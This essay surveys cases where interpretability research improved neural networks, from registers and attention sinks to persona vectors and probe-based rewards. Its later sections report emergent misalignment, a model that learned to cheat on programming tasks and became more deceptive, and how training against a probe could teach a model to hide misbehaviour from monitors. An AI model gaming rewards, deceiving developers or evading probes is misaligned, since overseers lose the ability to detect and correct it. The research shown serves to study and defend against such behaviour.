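*Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (Zeiler and Fergus, 2013) describes a tool that runs a convolutional network backwards. The tool keeps one activation, sets the others in its layer to zero, and approximately reverses each operation to produce a picture of the pattern that caused the activation. The pictures revealed two faults in AlexNet. The first layer picked up very fine and very coarse patterns but little in between, and the second layer contained aliasing, false patterns that appear when a network samples fine detail too sparsely. For example, if a network samples every 4 pixels,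 stripes that repeat every 5 pixels look like stripes that repeat every 20. Sampling every 2 pixels avoids this.

Zeiler and Fergus therefore cut the filters to 7 pixels and the stride to 2. Their copy of AlexNet left the right label out of its five best guesses for 18.1% of images. The new network did so for 16.5%, and a combination of several networks for 14.8%, the best published result at the time.

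Other engineers would probably have found this change soon, since filter size and stride are among the first things they vary. Still, the change guided by the diagnosis helped more than the unguided changes in the same paper. Altering the width of AlexNet's last hidden layers gave no improvement, and enlarging the middle layers of the new network cut the error by only another 0.5 points. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the diagnosis, because the new network also had denser connections, and halving the stride made the first layer process about four times as many positions.

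*What Do We Understand About Convolutional Networks?*, a 2018 review, raises the wider objection that interpretations of visualisations are subjective, because the inventors of a method usually judge its pictures by eye. The fix itself did not last. Many current image models are vision transformers, which cut a picture into patches of perhaps 16 pixels square, equivalent to using a 16-pixel filter with a stride of 16.

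### Induction heads and the search for a cheaper transformer

Attention consists of many separate heads. Each head gives every token three lists of numbers, called a query, a key and a value. The head scores earlier tokens by how well their keys match the current token's query, turns the scores into weights that add up to 1, and outputs the weighted average of the values.

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) studied pairs of attention heads that continue repeated patterns. Suppose a story has mentioned "Zelda Quigley" and the model has just read "Zelda" again. A head in an earlier layer has added to each token a record of the token before it, so "Quigley" carries a record of "Zelda". The second head, called the induction head, matches the current token to that record and makes "Quigley" more likely to come next. The pair can do this with names that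 never appeared in training.

Language models predict tokens late in a text better than early ones because they can use the preceding text. Olsson and colleagues measured this improvement as the difference in loss between the 500th token and the 50th. In transformers with more than one layer, most of the improvement appeared during a short phase early in training, just as the induction heads formed. Removing these heads from small models greatly reduced the improvement, but the evidence for large models was only correlational. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that removing all the induction heads from models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters reduced their accuracy on artificial sequences to chance, while removing as many other heads at random had little effect. Without its induction heads, a model with 3 billion parameters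 lost much of its accuracy but stayed above chance.

Engineers looking for an alternative to attention took up the finding. Attention compares every token with all earlier ones, so its cost grows with the square of the text's length. A state space model instead keeps a summary of fixed size, x, and updates it at each token u:

xₜ = Axₜ₋₁ + Buₜ

State space models need less computation than transformers, but in 2022 they were worse at predicting text. *Hungry Hungry Hippos* (Fu, Dao and colleagues, 2022) used two artificial tasks to find out why. In one, the model had to recall which token followed a special marker. Attention scored 100%, and two existing state space models scored 36% and 7%. In the other, associative recall, the model read a sequence such as "a 2 c 4 b 3 d 1 a" and had to answer "2". The state space models did better on this task but still scored below attention.

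The researchers concluded that these models were bad at remembering what had followed a particular token and at comparing tokens, so they designed a layer called H3 to do both. One part of H3 shifts its memory along by one place at each token to keep track of what came just before, and another part stores items for much longer. Multiplication links the two parts, so that when "2" follows "a", the layer puts "2" in the long-term store and outputs it when "a" appears again.

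The table shows how well models of about 125 million parameters then predicted ordinary web text. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, so lower is better.

| Model | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| S4D (state space model) | 24.9 |
| Gated State Spaces | 24.0 |
| H3 | 21.0 |
| Transformer | 20.6 |
| Gated State Spaces with two attention layers | 19.8 |
| H3 with two attention layers | 19.6 |

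H3 closed most of the perplexity gap with the transformer. A hybrid containing H3 layers produced the more striking result, beating the transformer by 1.0 points, but the analysis deserves less credit for this because a rival hybrid without H3 layers beat the transformer by 0.8.

Of these cases, H3 has the clearest link to mechanistic interpretability, because work by Olsson and colleagues motivated the tasks that Fu and colleagues used. But the associative recall task dates from a 2016 paper, and an engineer could have used it to find the same weakness without knowing about induction heads.

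Better designs soon overtook H3. *Simple linear attention language models balance the recall-throughput tradeoff* (Arora, Eyuboglu and colleagues, 2024) compared models of about 360 million parameters. H3 had a perplexity (lower is better) of 10.60, against 8.64 for Mamba, a newer state space model, and 8.39 for a strong transformer. The paper also proved that, to recall everything exactly, a model that summarises text as it processes it needs a memory that grows in proportion to the text. The paper's own design, Based, combines exact attention over short stretches of text with linear attention, a cheaper approximation that compresses the rest. At 1.3 billion parameters, Based averaged 28.6 on three tests that demand recall, against 22.3 for Mamba. The transformer averaged 50.5, but Based generated text about 24 times faster.

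Some current models mix the two kinds of layer. According to Sebastian Raschka's *gated attention*, the 397-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen3.5 has 45 layers of Gated DeltaNet, a form of linear attention, and 15 of full attention. The H3 hybrid was an early example of such a mix, but its rival was too, so the success of these mixed models is weak evidence for the value of induction heads.

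### Spare tokens for vision transformers

*Vision Transformers Need Registers* (Darcet, Oquab and colleagues, 2023) started from a weakness in Meta's image model DINOv2. The model was strong at many tasks, but a program that locates objects using a model's internal outputs did much worse with DINOv2 than with its predecessor, DINO. DINOv2's attention maps also had bright spots in empty parts of the picture.

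The spots came from about 2% of the tokens, whose activations were roughly ten times larger than normal. These tokens belonged to patches that looked much like their neighbours, as patches of plain background do. A linear probe correctly predicted a patch's position for 42% of ordinary tokens but only 23% of the outliers. Yet a classifier given a single token identified the type of aircraft in the picture 79% of the time when the token was an outlier and 17% of the time when it was ordinary. Darcet and colleagues inferred that the network was discarding the contents of uninformative patches and reusing their tokens to hold information about the whole picture.

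If so, the network needed somewhere else to store this information. The researchers added four extra tokens, called registers, to the input and discarded them at the end, which increased computation by less than 2%. The outliers disappeared from the patches, and the registers took over their role. On one dataset, the object-finding score rose from 35.3% to 55.4%, although the original DINO still scored higher, at 61.9%. A standard score for labelling every pixel rose from 46.6 to 47.9, and accuracy at classifying whole pictures rose from 84.3% to 84.8%. In another model, OpenCLIP, object-finding got slightly worse.

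This is the strongest of Potts's examples. The diagnosis came first, it implied a specific remedy, and the remedy worked best on the task that had exposed the problem. A 2020 design called Memory Transformer had already added tokens similar to registers to improve translation. Somebody might have tried them on images without the diagnosis, but a gain of half a point in classification would have given little reason to look further.

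*Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (2025) identifies the neurons that create the outliers and edits those neurons' activations to imitate registers in a finished model without retraining it. This change would be very hard to find by trial and error. *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?* (2026) studies how much different designs benefit from registers, and includes tests in which the registers form part of the final description of the picture instead of being thrown away.

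### Attention sinks and long texts

Language models have a similar habit. An attention head turns its scores x₁, x₂ and so on into weights with a function called softmax:

weight of token i = exp(xᵢ) / (exp(x₁) + exp(x₂) + …)

A head's attention weights always add up to 1, so it must attend to something even when no earlier token is relevant. *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks* (Xiao, Tian and colleagues, 2023) found that in several models the surplus attention goes to the first few tokens, which the paper named attention sinks. When the researchers replaced those tokens with line breaks, the model attended to the line breaks just as heavily. The first tokens draw this attention because of their position, which lets every later token attend to them.

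The discovery that some attention heads put most of their weight on the first token explained a failure that had puzzled engineers. A chatbot stores the keys and values of earlier tokens, and in a long conversation they fill its memory. Keeping only the most recent ones saves memory, but the output turned to nonsense as soon as the first tokens were dropped. Suppose a head gives a weight of 0.9 to the first token and shares 0.1 among the others. Without the first token, softmax scales up the other weights so that they add up to 1, making each ten times as large as it should be.

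The remedy was to keep the first four tokens as well as the recent ones. On a long book, this reduced the perplexity of Llama-2-13B from 5,158 to 5.40. A fairer comparison is with an existing method that recalculated everything for each new token. The new method was about as accurate and up to 22 times faster. The model still loses whatever falls between the first four tokens and the recent ones, so the method doesn't lengthen its memory. An engineer could have tried keeping the opening tokens by luck, but without the attention maps there was no obvious reason to.

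Developers have since built sinks into models. Evan Miller had proposed adding 1 to the softmax denominator so that all the attention weights can be close to zero. According to the survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026), OpenAI's gpt-oss and Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Flash add a learned term for each head. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) cites Miller as well as Xiao and colleagues. *Abstention and Noise Filtering* (2026) reports that the learned term takes 34% to 48% of the attention in gpt-oss-20b.

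The built-in sink may not do everything the old sinks did. It has no value attached, so a head cannot use it to add a constant to its output. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (2025) suggests that gpt-oss still relies on very large activations at the first token for this purpose.

### Gated attention

A sink works like a volume control. If a head puts weight s on a token whose value is zero, its output is (1 − s) times the average it would otherwise have produced. With s at 0.9, the head contributes a tenth as much. *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* (2026) uses this equivalence to treat ordinary sinks, learned sinks and explicit gates as versions of one mechanism. An explicit gate multiplies the head's output Y by a number between 0 and 1, which the model computes from the current token's activations X:

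Y′ = Y × σ(XW)

Here W is a set of learned weights, and σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1.

*Gated Attention for Large Language Models* (Qiu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 30 variants in models with 1.7 and 15 billion parameters. The table gives some results for the larger model.

| Change | Added parameters | Perplexity | MMLU | Attention on first token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
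| None | 0 | 6.026 | 58.79% | 46.7% |
| More query heads | 201 million | 5.953 | 58.45% | not given |
| Four more experts | 400 million | 5.964 | 58.84% | not given |
| One gate per head | 1.6 million | 5.792 | 60.05% | 7.3% |
| One gate per number in the output | 201 million | 5.761 | 60.82% | 4.8% |
| The same, but never below 0.5 | 201 million | 5.900 | 60.05% | 45.1% |

The gated models outperformed larger models, a kind of baseline missing from the H3 hybrid's comparison with a transformer. When the gate could not close, as in the last row, the attention sink returned and more than half of the reduction in perplexity disappeared. Gating also let the smaller model train at learning rates that made the ungated version fail.

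Gating made the biggest difference on long texts. After the researchers extended the smaller model's limit to 128,000 tokens, the ungated version scored 31.65 on the RULER long-text test and the gated version scored 58.82. At 32,000 tokens, before the extension, the scores were 79.50 and 79.77, so attention sinks do little harm at lengths the model has trained on. Qiu and colleagues suggest that sinks adapt badly when engineers change how the model represents position, but they do not prove it.

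However, the gain came mainly from careful comparison of designs. Qiu and colleagues began by examining an existing design that used gates to choose among several sets of weights. Most of the benefit remained when they left only one set, so that there was nothing to choose. They therefore tested gates in many places, found the best place, and used the sink measurements to help explain why it worked.

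Internal analysis may still have supplied part of the background. A 2023 paper, *Quantizable Transformers*, had already used gates to remove extreme attention and oversized activations from smaller models. According to *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* (2026), the idea that a head may need a way to do nothing comes from research older than the term "attention sink". *What Makes Position Zero Special?* (2026) reports methods other than gates that reach a similar loss without the extra memory that a gate uses in training.

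Alibaba adopted the gate quickly. The conference version of *Gated Attention for Large Language Models* reports its use in Qwen3-Next, and LMSYS's *Qwen3.8-Flash-Next* (2026) traces the combination of Gated DeltaNet and gated attention from Qwen3.5 through Qwen3.8. In August 2026 the Qwen team previewed its Qwen4 design, which pairs Gated DeltaNet with a new sparse form of attention. The performance of these models doesn't show how much the gate contributed, because Alibaba Cloud's *Qwen3-Next* announcement lists several other changes made at the same time. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) reports that the published evidence covers only contexts up to 128,000 tokens and models up to 15 billion parameters, well short of what developers now deploy.

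### Positional encodings

Potts's example of word order is also relevant to current models. Rotary position embedding (RoPE), the best-known scheme based on the distance between tokens, rotates each query and key by an angle that grows with its position. If the angle is 10° per token, tokens at positions 2 and 5 rotate by 20° and 50°, and tokens at positions 1,002 and 1,005 rotate by 10,020° and 10,050°. The difference is 30° in both cases, and position affects the match between query and key only through that difference. Another scheme, ALiBi, lowers the attention score by an amount that grows with the distance between tokens.

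Xiao and colleagues note that RoPE performs poorly on texts longer than those used in training, and they found that models with ALiBi broke down on much longer texts. Engineers therefore adjust RoPE's angles so that models can handle longer texts, but this can worsen performance on shorter ones. In experiments by Qiu and colleagues, the adjustment lowered the ungated model's score on texts of 4,000 tokens from 88.89 to 82.90. Raschka reports that Qwen's gated attention layers apply RoPE to only part of each query and key.

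This case says the least about studying trained networks, because a designer can derive RoPE's main property from geometry without opening a model.

### How much the cases prove

Potts picked these examples because they succeeded. Such a list cannot show how often studying a network's internals improves it, because the list would look the same whether five successes came from ten attempts or five thousand. Potts also accepts that many of the analyses behind AI progress were informal, mixing observation with intuition and trial and error, but argues that they count as interpretability. If every careful look at a network counts as interpretability, though, almost any improvement would support the claim and none could count against it.

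It is harder to judge whether these improvements would have been found without studying the models' internals. That depends partly on whether others reached the same change by a different route. Memory tokens existed before registers, the recall task existed before induction heads had a name, and researchers arrived at the gate in Qwen by comparing designs. It also depends on how many options a blind search would have to cover. Engineers could easily have tried every reasonable filter size for AlexNet, but they could hardly have edited the right neurons in a vision transformer by chance.

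Even when a change was likely to come eventually, the analysis may have brought it forward. A team that finds in 2023 what others would have found in 2025 gains two years of use. Estimating the time gained would require something like a comparison between two teams with the same budget, only one of which could study the model's internals. None of these papers reports such an experiment.

The share of overall progress that came from studying models' internals is also unknown. Each paper measures its change against its own baseline, and adding up the gains would count some of them twice, because sinks, gates and registers all deal with related patterns of attention.

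### Whether such gains make AI less safe

On an AI safety forum, one sceptic challenged supporters of interpretability to name one substantial, state-of-the-art advance that such research had decisively influenced. Another participant offered Hyena, a design for long texts whose developers cited work on induction heads. It was a poor example, because Arora and colleagues later found that Hyena, like H3, recalled less than newer designs with the same amount of memory. Potts's list is a better answer. Registers come closest to meeting the challenge, since they followed from a diagnosis and set a new record for self-supervised image models on tasks such as labelling every pixel. None of the cases shows that interpretability decisively shaped a leading language model.

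The sceptic was defending interpretability against the worry that understanding networks could make them more capable, and so bring dangerous systems closer before anybody knows how to control them. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI, supports interpretability research but argues that some of it should stay private. He proposes that researchers in different organisations share such findings freely with each other, provided they commit not to use them to advance capabilities.

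Soares accepts that secrecy slows research, and guesses that interpretability is not yet close to insights that would greatly improve AI. For now, growing the field is important and secrecy would hinder it. But if interpretability ever becomes good enough to make a real difference to safety, Soares expects that it will produce serious capability gains first, and that researchers will need to start working privately before then. Soares also considers it much more urgent to stop publishing research that aims directly at capabilities.

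Others would decide whether to publish based on the finding. One proposal is to be more careful with results that make training cheaper than with results that help people control a model. The forum post *Deconfusing "Capabilities vs. Alignment"* distinguishes small improvements to existing designs from discoveries that open up a new approach. Its author guesses that interpretability is mostly too slow to help with small improvements, because engineers can try them faster than they can analyse a network, but is less sure about new approaches. A commenter suggests keeping findings private by default, but the author doubts that this would do more good than harm.

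The cases don't support the sceptic's claim that interpretability has had almost no effect on capabilities. Registers improved image models, and published work on sinks preceded OpenAI's use of them in gpt-oss. The sceptic proposed measuring general ability and safety separately, and by that test these are capability gains, since the papers measured accuracy, prediction and speed, not harmful behaviour. Yet the gains are too small and too easy to reach by other routes to show that interpretability has greatly accelerated AI. The cases are also evidence against the guess in *Deconfusing "Capabilities vs. Alignment"*, because the changes that lasted were mostly small additions to existing designs, while H3, the most ambitious departure, soon fell behind.

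Secrecy among safety researchers would have prevented few of these changes, because most came from teams at Meta, Alibaba and universities that were openly trying to build better models. The exception is the work on induction heads, which Olsson and colleagues presented as a contribution to safety and which Fu and colleagues used within ten months to design H3. If Anthropic had kept the finding private, H3 might have come later, but the outside researchers who removed induction heads from newer models in 2025 would have had no published claim to test.

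## Experiments that use internal signals to train or design models

Registers and gates improved capability, but experiments that change how a model trains can also address safety, because researchers can test the same model for unwanted behaviour and general ability. Since 2025, several teams have run such experiments using signals from inside the model. Some add a direction to the activations during training, some turn a probe's output into a reward, and others constrain the model's design to make the trained model easier to interpret.

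### Preventing a trait by supplying it

Developers often fine-tune a finished model by training it further on a smaller set of examples. The model can learn more from these examples than the developer intended. In 2025 Anthropic introduced persona vectors, directions in a model's activations that correspond to traits such as malice, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and a tendency to make things up.

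According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), researchers can extract such a vector automatically from a description of the trait in ordinary language. *Shifting the Gradient* (2026), which studies why the method protects models, gives the steps:

1. Have a model answer questions that might bring out the trait, first with instructions to show it and then with instructions to show its opposite.
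2. Have a second model discard the answers that do not follow the instructions.
3. Average the activations over all the tokens of the remaining answers, separately for each group and each layer.
4. Subtract the average for the opposite from the average for the trait.

If malicious answers average (0.9, 0.4) and kind ones average (0.1, 0.4), the vector is the difference, (0.8, 0). The second number cancels out because it reflects what the two groups share, such as their topics. Researchers keep the vector from the layer where adding it changes the model's behaviour most.

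A developer can use the vector to monitor a model, or subtract it from the activations of a finished one. A less obvious use is to add it during fine-tuning, so that the model does not learn the trait. Suppose the training examples fit best when the activation along the trait's direction is 1. The model itself contributes a, and the researchers add a fixed amount s, so the loss is

(a + s − 1)²

and its slope is 2(a + s − 1). If s is 0 and a starts at 0, the slope is −2, and training raises a until it reaches 1. If s is 1, the slope is 0 from the start, so training leaves a where it is. The researchers stop adding s once training ends, and the activation falls back to 0. The model can still learn everything else in the examples. The amount matters, though. With s at 0.6, the model would learn the remaining 0.4 for itself, and in a real network the right amount varies from one example to the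 next.

This preventative steering avoids the problem Goodfire had when it deleted the pirate voice from the gradient. If the researchers supply the trait, training doesn't push the model to learn it another way. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) describes an alternative that removes the unwanted directions from the activations throughout fine-tuning, so the model has to learn the task without them.

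Anthropic tested preventative steering on two open models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. The method limited the traits that the training examples would otherwise have instilled, with little or no loss of accuracy on the MMLU exam questions. Subtracting the vector from a finished model also reduced the trait, but made the model less capable. *In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (2025) also points out that steering a finished model does nothing to stop a misaligned model from emerging in the first place.

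A developer can apply the same logic without access to the model's internals. In inoculation prompting, each training example comes with an instruction that asks for the unwanted trait. Because the instruction already explains the trait, the model learns to show it when asked rather than in general. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) argues that this is simpler than steering because only the prompt changes. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) calls inoculation prompting the leading defence against the broad misbehaviour that narrow training can cause, but notes that restoring the instruction, or a paraphrase of it, can bring the misbehaviour back. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) cites an experiment in which inoculation reduced such misbehaviour by 75 to 90%, and adds that developers do not commonly use preventative steering when training models for release. Preventative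 steering therefore has to outperform both ordinary fine-tuning and a well-chosen prompt to justify the extra work.

### The features behind emergent misalignment

In 2025, Betley and colleagues discovered that fine-tuning OpenAI's GPT-4o on code with deliberate security flaws made it give malicious answers to unrelated questions. Researchers call this broad misbehaviour emergent misalignment. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) reports the same effect from training on bad advice about subjects such as health, law and car maintenance, with about 6,000 examples for each. Asked for quick ways to make money, a model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme.

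To find the cause, the OpenAI team trained a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features on the activations of the model underlying GPT-4o. They measured how active each feature was before and after fine-tuning, then steered with each of the 1,000 whose activity had risen most. Ten features had strong effects. Adding one of them made the original GPT-4o misbehave, and subtracting it made the misaligned versions behave better. The most powerful feature, which the team named the "toxic persona", responds to quotations from morally dubious characters. Several others respond to sarcasm.

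These features suggest why narrow training has broad effects. A model learns to imitate many kinds of characters from its pretraining text. Fine-tuning on bad advice can lower the loss by strengthening a character who would give such advice, and the model then also shows that character's other habits.

OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) reports that steering against the toxic persona almost completely suppressed misalignment in the model trained on insecure code, but was less effective in the one trained on bad legal information. When the team steered strongly enough to produce misalignment, some answers became incoherent or broke off.

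OpenAI's December 2025 follow-up, *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, looked instead at features that had become weaker. One of them is most active where the assistant's reply begins, and the passages that activate it most strongly resemble ChatGPT's usual explanatory tone. Strengthening this feature brought misalignment below 1% in every misaligned model the team tested, while keeping incoherent answers below 1%. This is a better result than the toxic persona gave, but coherence is weak evidence of ability, since a fluent answer can still be wrong.

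OpenAI's recommended repair, fine-tuning the misaligned model on about 120 examples of secure code, did not use the features. It reduced the model's misalignment score to 0.1%, which was a single ambiguous answer. Fine-tuning on correct health advice reduced the score to 0.5%. A developer could have done the same without knowing about the toxic persona, so this study did more to explain the problem than to improve the remedy.

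The features may be more useful as a warning. Wang and colleagues trained models on mixtures of good and bad examples. Misbehaviour appeared in their tests when 25% of the health advice or 75% of the code was bad. The toxic persona feature was already much more active when only 5% of the examples (300 of 6,000) were bad and the behavioural score was still zero. It was also more active in a model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks. That model scored zero on the main misalignment test, but other tests showed that it had become more deceptive.

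In both cases the internal signal revealed something the standard behavioural test had missed, but the researchers had chosen the feature because they already knew what kind of misbehaviour to expect. As a partial check, they ranked the features again using only the fine-tuning examples, without the questions that revealed the misbehaviour. The toxic persona feature and three sarcasm features were still among the top 100, few enough for a person to read. That person would still have to recognise them as dangerous without having seen their effects.

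### Rewards from a model's own activations

Reinforcement learning trains a model by scoring its outputs and making high-scoring ones more likely. It works well for mathematics and code because a program can check the answers quickly. Checking a biography takes much more work because somebody has to look up every claim. Yet a model's activations often contain information about whether a claim is true, even when its output sounds confident.

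Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Features as Rewards*, used this information to make Google's Gemma 3 12B hallucinate less, that is, state fewer falsehoods as fact. The team, from Goodfire, first had a stronger model with web search, Gemini 2.5 Pro, label the claims in Gemma's answers, and trained probes to imitate its verdicts. The system then works in three steps:

- One probe finds the factual claims in an answer, and another estimates how likely each is to be false.
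- When a claim looks false, Gemma has to keep it, retract it or correct it.
- During training, a further probe scores the retraction or correction. The reward is this score multiplied by ratings for legibility and relevance, which the original Gemma provides.

Goodfire spent about $3,800 on rewards for the first 300 training steps. It estimates that using Gemini with web search instead would have cost about $344,000, or ninety times as much.

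The main result is a 58% reduction in hallucinations, but most of it depends on running the probes alongside the trained model. For every 100 false claims the original Gemma makes, the trained model alone makes 90. Inserting retractions and corrections as the model writes prevents another 35, partly because later sentences no longer build on the mistake. These interventions also directly resolve a net 13 more, leaving 42. To achieve this, the system generates 32 candidate interventions for each suspicious claim and uses the probes to choose among them.

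The untrained Gemma, with the probes and interventions added in the same way, already showed a reduction of roughly 31%. Goodfire's announcement, *Features as Rewards*, attributes 24.9 points of this to the effect on later text. Reading the activations therefore helped even without changing the weights. The probes caught only 56% of the trained model's false claims. Of those, the model corrected 22%, retracted 36% and handled the remaining 42% badly.

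General ability hardly changed. Over ten standard benchmarks, the average score was 63.4% both before and after training.

| Benchmark | Original Gemma | After training |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions) | 69.2% | 67.2% |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 26.3% | 27.3% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 72.3% | 73.0% |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 23.3% | 23.0% |
| BBH (varied reasoning) | 55.4% | 55.2% |

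The largest change was a two-point drop on MMLU. MMLU has about 14,000 questions, so sampling error alone would rarely produce a drop that big, and the drop is surprising for a model trained to be more accurate about facts. The mathematics scores are also hard to interpret. Google reports 83.8% on MATH for the original model, so Goodfire's test set-up measured only part of the model's ability and might have hidden a loss.

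The trained Gemma made 63.4 checkable claims per answer, almost the same as the original's 63.6, so it did not reduce its false claims simply by saying less. In 1,000 blind comparisons, Gemini chose the trained model's answer 50.9% of the time. Gemini also supplied the labels for training the probes and graded the final results, so any systematic error it makes would affect both, although the researchers audited its labels by hand.

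Prasad and colleagues compared the probes with one simple alternative, having Gemma rate its own interventions from 1 to 10. With 256 candidates, selecting by probe succeeded nearly 15 percentage points more often than selecting by rating. This is good evidence that the activations held useful information that was missing from the model's ratings.

### Finding training tasks of the right difficulty

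Rewards based on internal signals can also be used only to improve capability. Reinforcement learning needs tasks that the model solves sometimes but not always. If all eight attempts at a task succeed, or all eight fail, they get the same score and there are no better attempts to reinforce. Developers can have a second model write new tasks, but measuring the difficulty of each task requires repeated attempts, and one attempt at a software task can take tens of minutes.

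Wolf, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Solver Bottleneck*, replaced these attempts with a probe. Their method, PROPEL, came from a collaboration between Goodfire and the company Vmax. They generated a batch of tasks, had the target model (the solver) attempt each one, and trained a probe to predict from the task writer's activations whether a task had the right difficulty. They then used the probe's output as the reward for writing new tasks. The right difficulty meant that the solver succeeded on one, two or three of eight attempts for mathematics and coding puzzles, and on one or two of three attempts for software tasks, in which the task writer planted bugs in real programs.

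| Tasks | Solver | Useful tasks before | Useful tasks after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding puzzles | Qwen2.5 3B | 10.1% | 20.0% |
| Coding puzzles | Qwen2.5 7B | 5.3% | 12.6% |
| Mathematics | Qwen2.5 3B | 24.7% | 41.9% |
| Mathematics | Qwen2.5 7B | 16.6% | 27.9% |
| Bugs in programs new to the task writer | Qwen3.5 27B | 9.8% | 19.6% |

The researchers measured these shares with real attempts by the solver, not with the probe. They also trained a task writer on coding puzzles using the solver's actual results as the reward. Its useful share was only 14.0%, and training it took 53,700 solver attempts, compared with 22,600 to train the probe. Some of the improvement came from writing fewer broken puzzles, which can be rewarded without a probe by using an automatic check that takes little compute. Among puzzles that passed the check, the useful share was about 15% for both the original task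 writer and the one trained with real attempts, and 22% for the one trained with the probe.

The probes were only modestly more accurate than guessing. When useful and useless tasks counted equally, the probes classified 59% to 66% of them correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. A weak signal can still be valuable if it takes little enough compute to use on every task.

Training made the puzzles less varied. For the 3B solver, the most common topic made up 32% of the original coding puzzles, but after training about 74% were about sorting and ordering. Using two probes and rewarding only the lower of their scores reduced this to 69%, but the share of useful puzzles fell to 17.3%. Wolf and colleagues kept the solver fixed, so their main result is a better supply of training material. It remains unclear whether training on these tasks would make a model more capable than training on an alternative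 that took the same resources, and the concentration on sorting puzzles might limit any gain.

### When a measure becomes a target

Many safety researchers object to using internal signals in training. A probe for false claims only estimates whether a claim is false, and training rewards anything that lowers that estimate, whether or not the claims become more accurate. A model could learn to write text that the probe wrongly scores as true, or to represent false claims in a form that the probe does not detect. In the worst case, the model would still misbehave and the probe would no longer detect it.

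*Reading vs. Writing a Near-Oracle Internal Verifier* (Yeung and Ramaswamy, 2026) reports that a probe could identify correct answers almost perfectly and still make performance collapse once it became part of the reward. PROPEL's sorting puzzles had a milder problem. They were the right difficulty, but training made them less varied because the probe did not measure variety.

Goodfire's main safeguard is to run the probe on a frozen copy of the original model. The copy processes the trained model's text, and its weights never change, so the trained model cannot raise its reward by altering its own activations. It could still learn to write text that makes the probe give wrong results. Prasad and colleagues report that this did not happen to any serious extent, since Gemini also found fewer false claims. The reward probes selected successful interventions just as often from the trained model's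 activations as from the original's. Goodfire concludes that, in this case, the model could change its behaviour much more easily than it could change how it represents facts.

This result is a counterexample to the claim that training on a probe must always ruin it. However, it covers one behaviour in one model over 360 training steps, and the researchers accept that more training might produce a different result. Deception, the case that worries safety researchers most, is also harder because a web search can't confirm whether a model is deceiving its developers. They might therefore have no equivalent of Gemini to detect that a deception probe had stopped working.

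Goodfire has proposed running separate tests after training, and for these it favours flexible methods, such as a second model that answers questions about the first model's activations. It reasons that training may hide information from a simple probe more easily than from a tool that can read many kinds of representation.

### Models built to be readable

Developers can also make interpretability part of the design. In 2025 OpenAI trained small transformers with most of their weights forced to be zero. A layer of 1,000 neurons that each take inputs from 1,000 others has a million connections to examine, but only 5,000 if each neuron keeps just five. Because the models had so few connections, the researchers could often isolate the part that performed a simple task and follow it by hand. One such task was closing a piece of text in a computer program with the same kind of quotation mark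 that opened it.

Keeping most weights at zero makes a network less capable for its size, because it rules out most of the ways neurons could share information. OpenAI found that sparser weights made models easier to interpret but less capable, and that making the network larger eased this trade-off. Larger sparse networks are expensive, however, because ordinary AI chips multiply solid blocks of numbers and run little faster when zeros are scattered among them. The researchers also struggled to keep the networks interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights, far fewer than a leading language model has.

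Steerling-8B, which the company Guide Labs released in 2026, constrains the concepts instead of the connections. It builds on concept bottleneck models, which compute scores for concepts that people have named and use those scores to make the prediction. Suppose an email filter scores a message at 0.9 for "offers money" and 0.1 for "known sender", then multiplies the scores by 2 and −3:

2 × 0.9 − 3 × 0.1 = 1.8 − 0.3 = 1.5

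Anyone can see that the offer of money contributed 1.8 to the total and the sender contributed −0.3. If an engineer sets the money score to zero, they know in advance that the total will fall to −0.3. In an ordinary network, an engineer has to look for such concepts after training and test whether the model uses them.

Language is too varied for any list of named concepts to cover completely. *Graphical Design of Interpretable Architectures* (Barbiero, 2026) diagrams Steerling's main components and classes it as a residual model, in which part of the signal bypasses the named concepts. The bypass helps preserve the model's ability but limits how much of its output the concepts can explain. If the bypass added 4.5 to the email filter's total of 1.5, the concepts would account for only a quarter of the result. Readable concepts also do not make the whole network readable, because computing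 their scores may require a large part of it.

Barbiero translates the components into 33 lines of code, which shows that the design is compact but not how well the model performs. To measure how much the design reduces the model's ability, researchers would have to train an ordinary model on the same data with the same amount of computing. Comparing Steerling with another company's 8-billion-parameter model would not separate the effect of the design from the effects of differences in data and training.

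### How often findings lead to an improvement

In *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026) propose judging interpretability research by what people can do with it. They call work actionable if its insights about a model guide actions towards a goal outside interpretability, such as better performance or safety. The action must be a decision people would not otherwise have made. They then rate the work on how precisely it specifies the action and how well the action has been tested. A claim that findings "could inform safety research" scores low on both, while a method with measured benefits scores high.

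By this definition, the toxic persona feature would be actionable if a developer used it to reject a training dataset that had passed the behavioural tests. The 120 examples of secure code would not count, because a developer could have tried them without the finding.

Orgad and colleagues describe successful cases as "a relatively small fraction of the broader literature". Even at a 2025 workshop devoted to actionable interpretability, 21.8% of submitted papers had at least one reviewer who thought the work was not actionable enough. The other 78.2% did not necessarily improve a model. Orgad and colleagues also cite research that found that most citations of interpretability papers credit them with ideas rather than with changes to training, design or evaluation.

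*Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives a more optimistic picture. It surveys over 200 papers on practical uses of mechanistic interpretability, grouped under alignment, capability and efficiency. The survey shows that many researchers are trying to improve models, but neither it nor Potts's list can provide a success rate. Judging from both papers, measured improvements are probably no longer rare, but they still seem to be a minority of what the field produces.

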